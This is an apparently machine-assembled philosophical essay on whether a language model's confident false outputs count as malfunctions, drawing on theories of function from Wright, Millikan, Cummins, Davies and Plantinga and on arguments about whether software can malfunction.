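# Whether a False Output Is a Malfunction in a Language Model

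## The claim that a language model stating a falsehood is working normally

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, using patterns extracted from an enormous body of existing text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek run on these models. Much of what they write is true, but some is false, and the false statements usually sound as fluent and assured as the true ones. Engineers and journalists call these falsehoods "hallucinations". Some people who study the models think a hallucination means the system has gone wrong, while others think the system is doing just what its makers built it to do. They disagree partly about how the models work and partly about what it takes for anything to have a function, meaning something it is for or is supposed to do, and so about what counts as a malfunction.

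In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 three times, through its app in May 2025, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. The prompt requested the day and month only if the model knew them. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

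No two of those dates agree, so at least two must be wrong. The researchers also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. Two of the replies also named the wrong university. In November 2025, they asked newer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what the letters PGGB mean. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports three more made-up answers, including an investment fund and a "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

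Nothing crashed in any of these trials. DeepSeek's app answered the birthday question three times in a row, each time with a date in the requested format. The question is whether anything malfunctioned.

### How a language model is made

Making a chatbot takes several stages, and people who disagree about what a language model is for often have different stages in mind.

Developers begin by cutting a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that did come next would have received a higher probability. It repeats this across the whole collection. The quantity that training lowers or raises is called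 the training objective, and in pretraining it is prediction error. Nobody labels the sentences true or false, as OpenAI explains in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), its summary of the birthday study. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

At each step, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and a separate procedure picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The procedure can always pick the most probable token, or it can sample, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. Sampling can produce different answers to the same question, which is very likely why three attempts produced three dates. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing the probability distribution a model has learned with any single sample from it. One false date might be an unlucky draw,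 but three different false dates suggest that the model's probabilities were spread across many dates.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of instructions paired with good responses, collect human ratings of its answers, and, in fields such as mathematics, reward answers that pass a check. All of this changes the weights again. Lin stresses that these same weights hold what the model learned in pretraining, so no unchanged text predictor remains underneath the assistant.

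Last, an operator puts the model into a product. The operator writes standing instructions that accompany every user's question, and may add search, databases or filters. These additions can make a large difference. Lin cites GeneGPT, which gives a language model access to US government genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The birthday replies came from a post-trained model inside a consumer app, so they were produced after all of these stages.

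### The case against "hallucination"

In *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting* (Undark, 2023), biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu argue that nothing malfunctions when a chatbot produces a falsehood. When ChatGPT gives the population of Mars as 2.5 billion, they write, "it's behaving exactly as it was designed to." They say it was designed to make up plausible responses based on its training data, and to guess where the data run out.

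Bergstrom and Ogbunu object to the word "hallucination". In medicine, a hallucination is a false sense impression, which doctors treat as a sign that the patient's senses or cognition are not working properly. Applying the word to chatbots therefore implies that the system has lapsed from a healthy state. But a chatbot has no sense impressions, and it produces a wrong birthday for Kalai by the same procedure that produces the right one for Einstein, whose dates appear all over the training text. They consider "confabulation", the medical term for unknowingly filling a gap in memory with a false recollection, a closer fit, but it also implies a fault in the patient. They prefer "bullshit", by which they mean language meant to persuade without regard to truth.

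*How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) rejects that choice, arguing that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit. The ordinary meaning of "hallucination" may also have moved away from the clinical one. The Merriam-Webster definition quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) describes a plausible but false or misleading response from an AI algorithm, and does not mention a defect. A person can use "hallucination" in that sense and agree with Bergstrom and Ogbunu about everything else.

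Their own argument conflates the claim that the falsehoods follow directly from the designers' decisions with the claim that the designers set out to produce this kind of text. Only the second claim counts against calling the falsehoods malfunctions. If an engineer miscalculates a load and the bridge collapses, the collapse follows directly from the design, but nobody would say the bridge was serving its purpose.

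Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as an unintended outcome of training objectives and of the way the field scores its models, rather than an inherent deficiency in the models. OpenAI likewise rejects the idea that hallucination is a mysterious glitch. This is a third position, in which a model that states a falsehood has not broken, but nobody wanted the falsehood either.

Official documents, by contrast, often call false outputs malfunctions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and it lists fabricated information under malfunctions. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, a short public summary, states that AI systems "can malfunction" and gives misleading information as an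 example. Neither document defends the label. The category also includes loss of human control over AI, and it seems to cover harms that are caused neither by misuse nor by a system's spread through society. If that is all "malfunction" means there, the word implies no defect, and the experts and the biologists may disagree more about wording than substance.

### The argument in steps

Without the vocabulary of hallucination, the case for saying that nothing has malfunctioned runs like this:

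1. A thing malfunctions only if it fails at its function.
2. The function of a language model is to produce plausible text.
3. A false output can be perfectly plausible.
4. So a false output is not, as such, a malfunction.

A "false output" here is text from a model that states something untrue when read in the ordinary way. The conclusion follows from the premises only if premise 2 means that producing plausible text is the model's sole purpose. A clock radio that plays music well but shows the wrong time still fails at one of its functions. Likewise, if language models are supposed to write plausible text and also get facts right, a plausible falsehood meets only the first requirement.

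Premise 1 uses "only if" because failing at a function is not enough for a malfunction, which also requires a defect in the thing itself. An electric kettle that stays cold during a power cut fails at its function, but nothing is wrong with the kettle. So even if critics of the argument showed that DeepSeek-V3 was supposed to give correct dates, they would still have to show that the wrong ones came from a defect in the model. If a birthday appeared nowhere in the training text, getting it wrong looks more like a kettle staying cold in a power cut than like a broken kettle.

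The birthday replies illustrate premise 3 well. For any one person there are 364 wrong dates, each as well formed as the right one. The Mars example is stranger, because no informed reader would believe the population figure of 2.5 billion. The sentence only has the form of an answer to a question about population. To cover both examples, "plausible" has to mean something like "resembling the text people write in similar contexts", which is weaker than "believable". It has to keep that meaning in premise 2, because a model whose function was to produce believable text would have failed on the Mars question.

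In the birthday case, the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. The three replies were guesses, so they disregarded that instruction, and would have done so even if one had happened to be right. If following instructions is part of what an assistant is for, the replies were functional failures on that ground alone.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, argues that because the models are trained to predict the next word, they cannot count as "wrong" while the text is plausible. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, writes that the bare model has a "highly specific, well-defined function" that engineers can describe in mathematical terms. This supports the premise less than it seems to, because a description of what a device computes does not settle what the device is for, and Shanahan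 separates the bare model from the assistant built around it. Lin accepts that the models are mechanically next-token predictors, but considers it a misconception to treat that as a complete account of the deployed system.

Whether premise 2 is true depends on what gives a thing its function, which philosophers dispute. On an etiological theory, a thing's function is to produce the effect for which past items of its kind were selected. Prediction is then the obvious candidate for a base model's function, but post-training selects for other effects, possibly including true answers. If designers' intentions determine function, the premise depends on what developers meant to build. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, ranks admitting uncertainty above giving confident information that may be wrong, which suggests that OpenAI did not mean its models to produce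 only plausible text. If users and operators determine function, an airline's chatbot may have the function of telling passengers the airline's rules, whatever its developers trained it on.

Causal-role theories also raise a problem for premise 1. On these theories, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system around it, regardless of history. A part that makes no such contribution then seems to have no function to fail at, which makes it hard to say what a malfunction would be. A separate worry is that a program does what its code specifies, so perhaps programs can be badly designed but can never malfunction. The conclusion would then be true of spreadsheets too, and would not be specific to language models.

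Premise 3 can be challenged from teleosemantics, the family of theories that explains what a sign represents by its function. On some of these theories, a sign can be false only where something has the function of producing or using true signs. If they are right, premise 2 starts to undermine the argument it belongs to. If a model's only function is to produce plausible text, and nothing else has the function of producing or using true signs, then the model's outputs are not false.

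The words "as such" in the conclusion leave open the possibility that some falsehoods result from a malfunction. Suppose a corrupted file altered some of DeepSeek-V3's weights, and the model then got a date wrong that it used to get right. The new date would look as plausible as the old one, but the damaged model would predict text less well than before, and the corruption would be a defect by anyone's standard. The damage would be the evidence for a malfunction, and the false date would be a symptom of it.

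Real falsehoods also have different causes. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the correct answer, 1, could be worked out from the prompt alone. Kalai and colleagues link the mistake to models processing text as multi-letter tokens instead of single letters. A false output caused by an awkward representation of spelling may warrant a different diagnosis from one caused by a missing fact.

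### Repair, redesign and responsibility

Engineers who think a system has malfunctioned look for the defect and try to repair it. If the system is already working normally, there is nothing to repair, and the remedy is to build it differently. OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much a different model can change the results. The company's o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly and declined to answer 1%, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrongly and declined 52%. They answered nearly the same share correctly, 24% and 22%. The drop in false answers came with a different model that declined far more often, not with a repair to o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues want to go further in this direction by changing the tests so that each question states the penalty for a wrong answer. These results don't prove that o4-mini was free of defects,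 since a poor design may itself be a defect.

Responsibility is the other practical matter. The title of Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* states the concern, and Bergstrom and Ogbunu attribute the relevant intentions to a system's creators. Tribunals and courts have decided cases without any theory of function. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a chatbot gave a customer misinformation about refunds for bereavement travel. The tribunal held the airline liable and, as Lin recounts, rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could itself be responsible. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the same answer as a failure because nobody could have derived it from the airline's policy documents, regardless of its plausibility. Users have also been penalized. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting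 research that contained invented cases.

A theory of function would matter more in a dispute between an operator and a developer. If the model was made only to produce plausible text, an airline that uses it to answer questions about refunds looks at fault for using it for something else. If the developer supplied it as a source of correct answers, the airline has its own complaint against the developer.

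## What gives a thing a function, and what counts as malfunctioning

A human heart pumps blood, makes a thumping noise and adds about 300 grams to its owner's weight, but only pumping is its function. A theory of function has to explain why, and also why a heart too diseased to pump still has that function. The two main kinds of theory are etiological theories, which define a thing's function by the causal history that produced it, and causal-role theories, which define it by what the thing now contributes to a larger system. They agree about healthy hearts but not about diseased ones, so the choice between them matters when judging whether a device has malfunctioned.

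### Functions that come from history

The philosopher Larry Wright gave the etiological approach its best-known early form in a 1973 paper called "Functions". On Wright's analysis, the function of X is Z when two conditions hold:

- (a) X is there because it does Z.
- (b) Z is a consequence (or result) of X's being there.

Pumping meets both conditions. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the pumping results from the heart being there. The noise meets only condition (b), since making noise is not why animals have hearts.

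Wright's conditions depend heavily on the word "because". The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a leak in a hose carrying chlorine gas but passes out from the fumes before sealing it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes as a result of the leak. Wright's conditions therefore seem to make releasing gas the leak's function, which hardly anyone would accept.

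*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) restricts the kind of history that counts. Roughly, a thing has the "proper function" of doing F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, partly because of features it shares with them, and it exists now because they did F. Hearts qualify because ancestral hearts, by pumping blood, kept animals alive long enough to pass on the genes for hearts. The leak does not qualify because it is not a copy of earlier leaks.

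The other way for a thing to have the function F is to be produced by a device that has the function of doing F and normally does it by producing things of this sort. Millikan calls functions of this kind "derived". A chameleon's skin may turn a shade that no chameleon has shown before, yet that shade has the function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism that produced it has that function. A sentence that nobody has written before could get a function from its producer in the same way.

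Millikan denies that this theory overlaps with Wright's at all, because Wright did not take "because it does Z" to mean "because things like it did Z in the past". The historical reading can account for a diseased heart, which doesn't pump and so cannot be there because it pumps. On this reading, the heart is there because its owner's ancestors had hearts that pumped.

Karen Neander's narrower version covers only living things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* quotes her 1991 definition. In plainer words, a part's proper function is to do whatever parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors and their relatives reproduce, and so caused natural selection to favor the genes for the part.

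William Harvey worked out what the heart does more than two hundred years before Darwin published on natural selection. Several philosophers have therefore objected that "function" cannot mean anything about selection. Millikan answers that her theory, which defines function by a history of selection, does not describe what people have in mind when they use the word. It resembles the chemist's statement that water is H2O, which was true long before anyone knew it. Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects*, also holds an etiological theory but rejects this defense of it, arguing that the analysis of concepts has an important role in philosophy of science. The disagreement affects how much weight ordinary usage deserves. If Millikan is right, the fact that engineers and journalists call a chatbot's false answer a malfunction, or that biologists refuse to, does little to settle whether it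 is one.

If a thing's function depends on its history, an exact copy without that history would lack the function. Suppose scattered molecules came together by accident to form an exact double of a living person. The double's "heart" would pump blood, but Millikan holds that it would only resemble a real heart, that pumping blood would not be its function, and that no part of the double could be defective. The same reasoning would apply to a file of random numbers that happened to match the weights of DeepSeek-V3 exactly. It would produce the same answers as DeepSeek-V3, but its origin alone would give it no function, so it could not malfunction.

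Etiological theories also differ over how much selection they require. Buller's *Etiological Theories of Function* (1998) separates strong versions from weak ones. Strong versions require that the trait spread or survived because it did better than some rival. Weak versions require only that it contributed to the fitness of its bearers' ancestors, even if it had no rival. Other philosophers count only recent selection, because a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying, even though its distant ancestors flew.

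The history behind a function does not have to be evolutionary either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proposals that derive functions from learning, and one by Justin Garson in which selection does not require reproduction. On Garson's proposal, a process only has to keep some items and discard others, as may happen with connections in the brain. If Garson is right, an artificial network could in principle acquire functions through training.

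### Functions that come from a present contribution

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) argues that scientists usually mention a part's function to explain how the whole system does something, rather than why the part is there. An assembly line can build a product because the worker or machine at each point can perform a simpler task, and the function of each is to perform that task.

The definition has three ingredients: a part *x*, a system *s* that contains it, and an analysis *A* of how *s* is able to do something, ψ. The function of *x* in *s* is to φ, relative to *A*, just in case:

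- *x* is capable of φ-ing in *s*, and
- *A* appropriately and adequately explains the capacity of *s* to ψ, in part by appealing to the capacity of *x* to φ in *s*.

For the heart, *s* is the circulatory system, ψ is transporting food, oxygen and wastes, and φ is pumping.

Cummins's definition makes no reference to history, so it has more trouble than Wright's etiological theory in excluding heart noise as a function. The circulatory system makes a characteristic throbbing sound, and the beating of the heart explains it. Cummins replies that this analysis is too trivial to give the heart a function. He thinks an analysis is worthwhile to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and that the parts must be organized in a complex way to produce the whole's capacity. Explaining a noisy system by its noisy parts does poorly on all three counts.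 But Cummins admits that this is a matter of degree, and that making noise might be the heart's function relative to some other analysis. Medical diagnosis seems to provide one, since the noise helps explain how a doctor with a stethoscope detects a faulty valve.

On the causal-role theory, a whole system has no function unless it is part of something larger. Cummins says an organism can have a function within a hive, a corporation or an ecosystem. A language model would likewise need to be part of a larger system, such as an app or an airline's help desk, and its function could change with that system and with the capacity being analyzed.

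The causal-role theory has trouble with diseased hearts. The first clause of its definition requires that a part be capable of performing its function, so a heart that cannot pump does not have the function of pumping and cannot be failing at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same conclusion about causal-role functions in general, if they are dispositions that a part actually has. On the notion of function that allows for malfunction, by contrast, the pineal gland in the brain can have the function of secreting the hormone melatonin even when it is too damaged to secrete any. Under the causal-role theory, if an airline's chatbot were incapable of stating the refund rules correctly, doing so would not be its function in the help desk.

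Cummins deliberately leaves the intentions of designers and users out of his account of function. He allows that, given those intentions, people can properly say a device's function is to prevent accidents even if it cannot prevent any. Millikan concludes that Cummins has instead defined what it is for a thing to function *as* something. Clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle, but they have no purpose, and a cloud that passes over without raining is not defective. *Functions and Populations*, which defends the etiological approach, also accepts that the life sciences use more than one notion of function. The "proper function" sense allows function to be distinguished from both malfunction and side effect.

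This division of labor seems right. The causal-role theory is useful for explaining how a system works, and therefore for tracing a failure to the part responsible, but it cannot establish on its own that there has been a failure.

Some supporters of causal-role accounts define abnormal functioning as statistically atypical functioning, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Boorse, Carl Craver and Tim Lewens. On this view, a heart malfunctions if it pumps much less than most hearts do. But failure can be typical. If an epidemic weakened every heart, the average would fall and none would count as malfunctioning. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of a dissertation, all three gave wrong titles. A purely statistical standard would count such inventions as normal for as long as most models produced them.

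### Success, bad luck, unsuitable conditions and defects

A healthy heart in a healthy body performs its function by pumping blood. When a thing fails to perform its function, the cause may be in the thing itself or elsewhere.

A thing can fail to perform its function through bad luck. In an example of Millikan's that philosophers often repeat, most sperm cells never reach an egg, and most of those that fail are sound cells that were in the wrong place. Fertilizing eggs is still their function, because past successes were frequent enough to explain why there are still sperm. Millikan points out that the typical mating display may also fail to attract a mate. A language model's high rate of wrong answers therefore does not prove that the model is defective, or that answering correctly is not its function.

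In other cases the surroundings lack something the thing needs. A sound heart in a body without oxygen soon stops. If oxygen returns quickly enough, the heart can beat again, and it was never defective. If the heart goes without oxygen for too long, its muscle dies and it becomes defective, even though the cause was outside it.

Deciding which conditions are normal takes some care. Millikan considers and rejects several obvious answers:

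- Normal conditions cannot be the conditions in which the thing works properly, because "working properly" is the very idea that needs explaining.
- They cannot be average conditions. If someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, average conditions for mice would be those of outer space.
- They cannot be the best possible conditions, which for a mouse would include a world without cats.

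The relevant conditions for an organism are those in which its ancestors' behavior actually helped them survive, and for a designed object they are the conditions its makers built it for.

On a strict reading of that answer, bad luck is a special case of unsuitable conditions. Sperm cells have only ever succeeded when an egg was within reach, so a cell with no egg nearby lacks one of the conditions of its ancestors' success. The two cases still differ in practice, because living bodies supply their hearts with oxygen nearly all the time, whereas few sperm get near an egg even when everything goes as usual. But neither a stranded sperm cell nor a heart starved of oxygen has malfunctioned, so the exact line between bad luck and unsuitable conditions does not affect whether a given failure is a malfunction.

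A thing malfunctions when it is itself defective, as when a heart has a leaking valve or badly scarred muscle. In *On malfunctioning software* (2014), Floridi, Fresco and Primiero quote Neander's 1995 rule that a biological part malfunctions when it cannot do what it was selected for. They add that whether an artifact malfunctions also depends on its capacity to perform, not on how it performs in one or more uses. One false answer is therefore weak evidence that a language model is malfunctioning.

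Neander's "cannot" has to mean "cannot in normal conditions" if it is to distinguish a defective heart from a sound one without oxygen, since neither can pump. This suggests testing a thing by putting it in normal conditions and seeing whether it still fails. If even sound specimens usually fail, the test has to compare the thing with them. For example, a sperm cell without a working tail would be at a disadvantage compared with sound ones, however close the egg was.

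Millikan later came to think that malfunction, strictly speaking, is rare, and that most failures come from abnormal conditions, which can include the conditions in which the thing was formed. If radiation damaged a heart while it was developing, Millikan would say the heart was produced in abnormal conditions, not that it was malfunctioning. Many people would find this odd, since a cardiologist who finds a hole in a patient's heart calls the heart defective whatever caused the hole. The example also shows how easily a verdict can change with the period examined. A language model trained on corrupted text can be described as defective or as the product of abnormal training conditions, and its weights are the same either way.

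### Davies's objection

Defenders of etiological theories think their account of malfunction gives them a great advantage over causal-role theories. In 2000 the philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies argued that etiological theories have no such advantage, because they make malfunction impossible.

Natural selection favors some variants of a trait over others because the favored ones have a certain property. For hearts, that property is whatever enables them to pump. According to Davies, a theory that defines functions by past success must therefore define the functional kind by that property. A heart that lacks it, through disease or a defect present from birth, does not belong to the kind, and the standard "hearts are supposed to pump" applies only to members of the kind. So the diseased heart is not malfunctioning, because there is nothing it is supposed to do.

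Peppered moths help show that this argument is more than a trick with definitions. After industrial soot blackened the tree trunks around Manchester, birds overlooked moths with dark wings and ate the pale ones, so dark wings became more common. A pale wing in a sooty wood is a different variant that lacks the property selection favored, not a dark wing that has malfunctioned. Davies's opponents need to explain why a heart that cannot pump differs from the pale wing.

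They reply that a thing belongs to a functional kind because of its descent, not because it has the property that made its ancestors successful. Millikan gives the example of a child whose "sin" sounds more like "thin". The child has still pronounced "sin" badly, not "thin" well, and the natural explanation is that the child was copying other people's uses of "sin". Similarly, a diseased heart is still a heart because of its descent.

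The reply works best for damage that comes late. If a heart pumped for sixty years before an infection ruined it, it once had the property that selection favored, so it belonged to the kind even by Davies's standard. To exclude it now, Davies would need to show that a member must keep the property to stay a member, and the argument about selection does not show that.

Hearts that were defective from the start are harder to classify, because descent alone is not enough. A person's lungs also descend from ancestors who had hearts, and so would a shapeless lump of tissue that grew where the heart should be. For the reply to work, the thing must also have developed in roughly the way working hearts do, or share enough of their structure.

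Holt-Oram syndrome, a rare disorder, seems to meet this condition. A mutation in a single gene, TBX5, often leaves a hole in the wall between the left and right sides of the heart. The organ is otherwise close to an ordinary heart and still pumps, though less well. It is much more natural to call it a defective heart than to say it isn't a heart.

"More or less" is vague, and nobody will be able to classify some cases between the heart with a hole and the shapeless lump. That seems a minor problem, since most cases are clear. But the reply does not remove Davies's deeper doubt about why the success of a thing's ancestors should set any standard for the thing itself. Davies would rather give up the notion of malfunction in nature altogether. The appeal to descent shows that an etiological theory can consistently allow for defective members, but it does not show that history creates genuine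 standards. If Davies is right, a history of selection cannot make either a false output or heart failure a malfunction.

The difference between later damage and a defect from the start also applies to language models. If a model used to give a correct date and can't after its stored weights are damaged, the damage is like the infection that ruins a working heart. But before calling a model defective because it has never been able to produce Adam Kalai's birthday, one would have to show that it belongs to a kind of thing that is supposed to produce such facts.

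### Faculties that do not aim at truth

Hearts and sperm cells produce nothing that could be true or false, but some human faculties produce beliefs. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), the philosopher Alvin Plantinga sets out to say what a true belief needs in order to count as knowledge. Plantinga calls this "warrant" and gives four conditions for it:

1. The faculties that produce the belief are working properly.
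2. They are working in an environment sufficiently like the one for which they were designed.
3. The part of the design plan that governs the belief has the production of true beliefs as its purpose.
4. The plan is a good one, so that beliefs formed according to it in that environment are very likely to be true.

A design plan specifies how a thing is supposed to work. Plantinga allows that evolution might have supplied ours without any designer.

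Plantinga needs the third condition because he thinks some faculties that produce beliefs are not aimed at truth. One example is the optimism of people who are seriously ill. A patient might have a three in ten chance of surviving but firmly believe it is nine in ten. If such confidence helps people survive, and humans tend toward it for that reason, then the optimism of a patient who recovers has served its function, even though the belief about the odds was false.

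The patient's optimism lacks a *truth-directed function*, meaning one that a thing fulfills only if what it produces is true. Memory and eyesight presumably have such functions. A faculty without one does not fail at its function just by producing a false belief, so the belief's falsity cannot be a malfunction.

The case of the optimistic patient matches the numbered argument about language models step by step, with "help the patient survive" in place of "produce plausible text". So it is not absurd to think that a system could assert something false while every part of it was working properly.

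However, the example does not support premise 2, that the function of a language model is to produce plausible text. People accept that optimism has a function other than truth because they have an independent explanation of how false confidence helps the sick. The fact that such beliefs are false or common would not have been enough to establish that function. Premise 2 needs its own explanation, based on how the models came about or what people built them to do.

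The patient also has other faculties. If a cataract makes the patient misread a thermometer, the false belief about the temperature comes from a defective eye, not from optimism. Since one person can have some faculties that aim at truth and others that don't, it may be a mistake to assume that a language model has a single function.

Even a faculty that aims at truth can produce a false belief without malfunctioning. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joan mistakes a small fox for a cat. If the light was poor, her eyes may be perfectly healthy. *Biological Mistake Theory and the Question of Function* argues more generally that organisms' mistakes are a distinct phenomenon and not just a kind of malfunction. Josefa Toribio similarly describes a "mindless misrepresentation" in a system that is not malfunctioning.

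Plantinga's fourth condition addresses the possibility that a faculty could aim at truth, follow its plan exactly in the right environment, and still produce mostly falsehoods because the plan was poor. Natural selection tends not to preserve faculties that fail too often at what they are for, but a designer can build something that has never worked. Millikan quotes Christopher Robin, who made a brake for a train and called it very good, although it hadn't worked yet. Whether such a brake malfunctions depends on whether a bad design counts as a defect in the object or only as the designer's mistake.

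Three questions therefore apply to any false output. What was the function of the system, or of the part that produced the output? Did it fail to perform that function? If so, was the cause a defect in the system or part, or was it bad luck or unsuitable conditions?

If DeepSeek-V3's only function was to produce plausible text, it did not fail when it gave three wrong birthdays, and the inquiry ends there. If its function was to give the right date or respond "I don't know", all three replies were failures. To decide whether they were also malfunctions, we would need to find out whether a properly working model, with the same prompt and the same gaps in its training text, would have done better.

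## Whether software can malfunction at all

Some philosophers hold that software can be badly designed but cannot malfunction. If they are right, DeepSeek-V3's wrong replies were not malfunctions, even if it was supposed to give the right birthday. Their reason is that a program has no parts that can wear out, as a kettle's heating element can. It consists of instructions, which a working computer carries out whether they are good or bad.

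### Turing's two kinds of error

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered the claim that machines cannot make mistakes, and thought it confused two kinds of error. An *error of functioning* occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine depart from its design. An *error of conclusion* occurs when a machine outputs a false statement, which is possible only if someone attaches a meaning to the output. Turing imagined a machine that only types "0 = 1" repeatedly. Each output is an error of conclusion, though the machine may be working as designed. He also considered a machine that draws general conclusions from particular cases, as scientists do, and any such method will sometimes produce false results.

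The reply "3 July" is an error of conclusion once a reader takes it as Adam Kalai's birthday. It is also an error of functioning only if a fault in the computers running DeepSeek-V3 caused it. That is unlikely, because ChatGPT and Llama made the same sort of mistake about Kalai's dissertation, so several companies' computers would all have had to be faulty.

A machine can make an error of conclusion without failing at anything. In Turing's imitation game, a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation, and Turing expected it to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose. A wrong sum would then be what the designers wanted. An electrical fault that made the machine give a perfect answer at the wrong moment would cause an error of functioning but no error of conclusion.

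The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* uses Turing's term "errors of conclusion" more loosely than Turing did. Turing's wording requires only that the statement be false, while the entry applies the term to machines that run correctly but fail at the tasks they were supposed to accomplish, for instance because the specification left out something users needed. On the entry's reading, classifying the birthday replies requires knowing what the model was supposed to do.

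Fresco and Primiero's *Miscomputation* (2013) gives a longer list of error types, and malfunction as philosophers of technology usually understand it is only one of them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, an error is conceptual if the requirements contradict one another, material if a program does not meet its requirements, and performable if the hardware breaks down. A wrong birthday from DeepSeek-V3 would be a material error if the model's requirements included correct dates, but not an error of any of these kinds if they covered only plausible text.

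### The argument that software cannot dysfunction

Floridi and colleagues divide malfunctions into dysfunctions and misfunctions. An individual item *dysfunctions* if it performs its function less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect of items of its type. For example, a car's starter motor with a few missing teeth usually works but fails whenever the gap lines up with the flywheel. An item *misfunctions* if it performs its function but also has a harmful side effect that it need not have. Certain Olympus film cameras, for example, took good pictures but overheated and could burn their users.

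Whether an individual item, which philosophers call a token, is dysfunctional depends on how it compares with others of its type. If all dart guns of a cheap model miss equally often, the model is poorly designed, but no single gun is dysfunctional.

To apply this to software, Floridi and colleagues describe a small program that calculates factorials. (The factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24.) Its production has five levels:

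1. The specification is to obtain the factorial of an integer.
2. The function definition states that the program takes an integer and returns an integer.
3. The algorithm returns 1 if the input is 0, and otherwise multiplies the input by the factorial of the number one smaller.
4. The program expresses the algorithm in the programming language C.
5. The physical implementation is a computer with enough memory to run it.

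Things can go wrong at any of these levels. If the algorithm added where it should multiply, the program would return 11 for an input of 4. The specification is also flawed, because negative integers have no factorials. Given −1, the program would try to compute the factorial of −2, then of −3, and so on without ever reaching 0. It would usually run out of memory and crash.

But every copy of the program would behave the same way on a working computer, so no copy would be less reliable than the others. If one copy did behave differently, Floridi and colleagues would look for the cause in the hardware. They conclude that a software token cannot dysfunction. So-called software malfunctions are usually design errors, for which only the designer is responsible.

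They also consider a programmer who means to write a program that multiplies *x* by *y* but mistakenly types *x* + *y*. Strictly, they argue, people should judge the finished software by whether it adds, which it does perfectly. A correct program can also go wrong because of a faulty compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. Since the compiler is itself software, they trace the fault to the compiler's design.

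Floridi and colleagues hold that single copies of software cannot misfunction either. In 2008, an update to the online game *EVE Online* included a file with the same name as one the operating system needed to start, and thousands of computers would not start. Every copy of the update had the flaw. They allow that a whole type of software can misfunction, but only in a loose sense, when a comparable type would not have the same side effect.

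This contradicts Millikan's claim that members of any functional category can be defective and so unable to do what they are for. Floridi and colleagues agree that software has functions, so they regard it as a counterexample.

Their treatment of the addition program is hard to accept. If people should judge a thing only by what its actual structure makes it do, nothing could ever fail. Even a heart with a leaking valve pumps exactly as its structure makes it pump. *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (Dewhurst 2020) applies this standard strictly to computation. An AND gate is a circuit that gives a high voltage only if both its inputs are high. Suppose its sensitivity drifts until one high input is enough, which makes it an OR gate. Dewhurst says it now computes OR correctly, so it has not miscomputed. But he allows that the gate may well be a malfunctioning component, which means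 that a thing can malfunction while doing what its present structure makes it do.

Computer viruses raise the same difficulty. In *Design, Malfunction, Validity*, Primiero points out that software altered by a virus complies with its modified design, so strictly speaking it is not malfunctioning. He regards this as an unsolved problem for theories of malfunction.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would not show that a chatbot that produces falsehoods is working as it should. Floridi and colleagues deny that the badly designed pens are dysfunctional, but they are also reluctant to say that the pens function properly, because the pens cannot achieve their purpose.

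### Whether software fixes what a machine does

De Haas and Houkes (2025) reply in *Can't Software Malfunction?* that the case against software malfunction rests on two untenable assumptions. The first, *self-containedness*, is that a piece of software is a complete unit in itself. The second, *complete control*, is that an engineer uses this unit to determine everything the machine does. If both were true, any unwanted behavior would have to come from the design or from broken hardware.

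They argue against complete control on the grounds that software has become too complex for any technique to locate every fault reliably. This is a good reason not to blame engineers for every failure, but a weaker reason to deny that the failures are design errors, since a flaw that nobody could have found may still have been in the design all along. The blog Entropic Thoughts takes the opposing view that software does not wear out or change by itself, so whatever is wrong with it was wrong from the first minute of deployment.

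Their objection to self-containedness is stronger. Many people and programs come between the writing of code and the behavior of a machine, so the results can vary even without a design error or hardware failure. With neural networks, one source of variation is the framework, the software used to build and run a model. Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023) report in *FetaFix* that converting a model from one framework to another can make its predictions considerably less accurate. But they attribute this to bugs in the conversion, which Floridi and colleagues could blame on the converter's designers.

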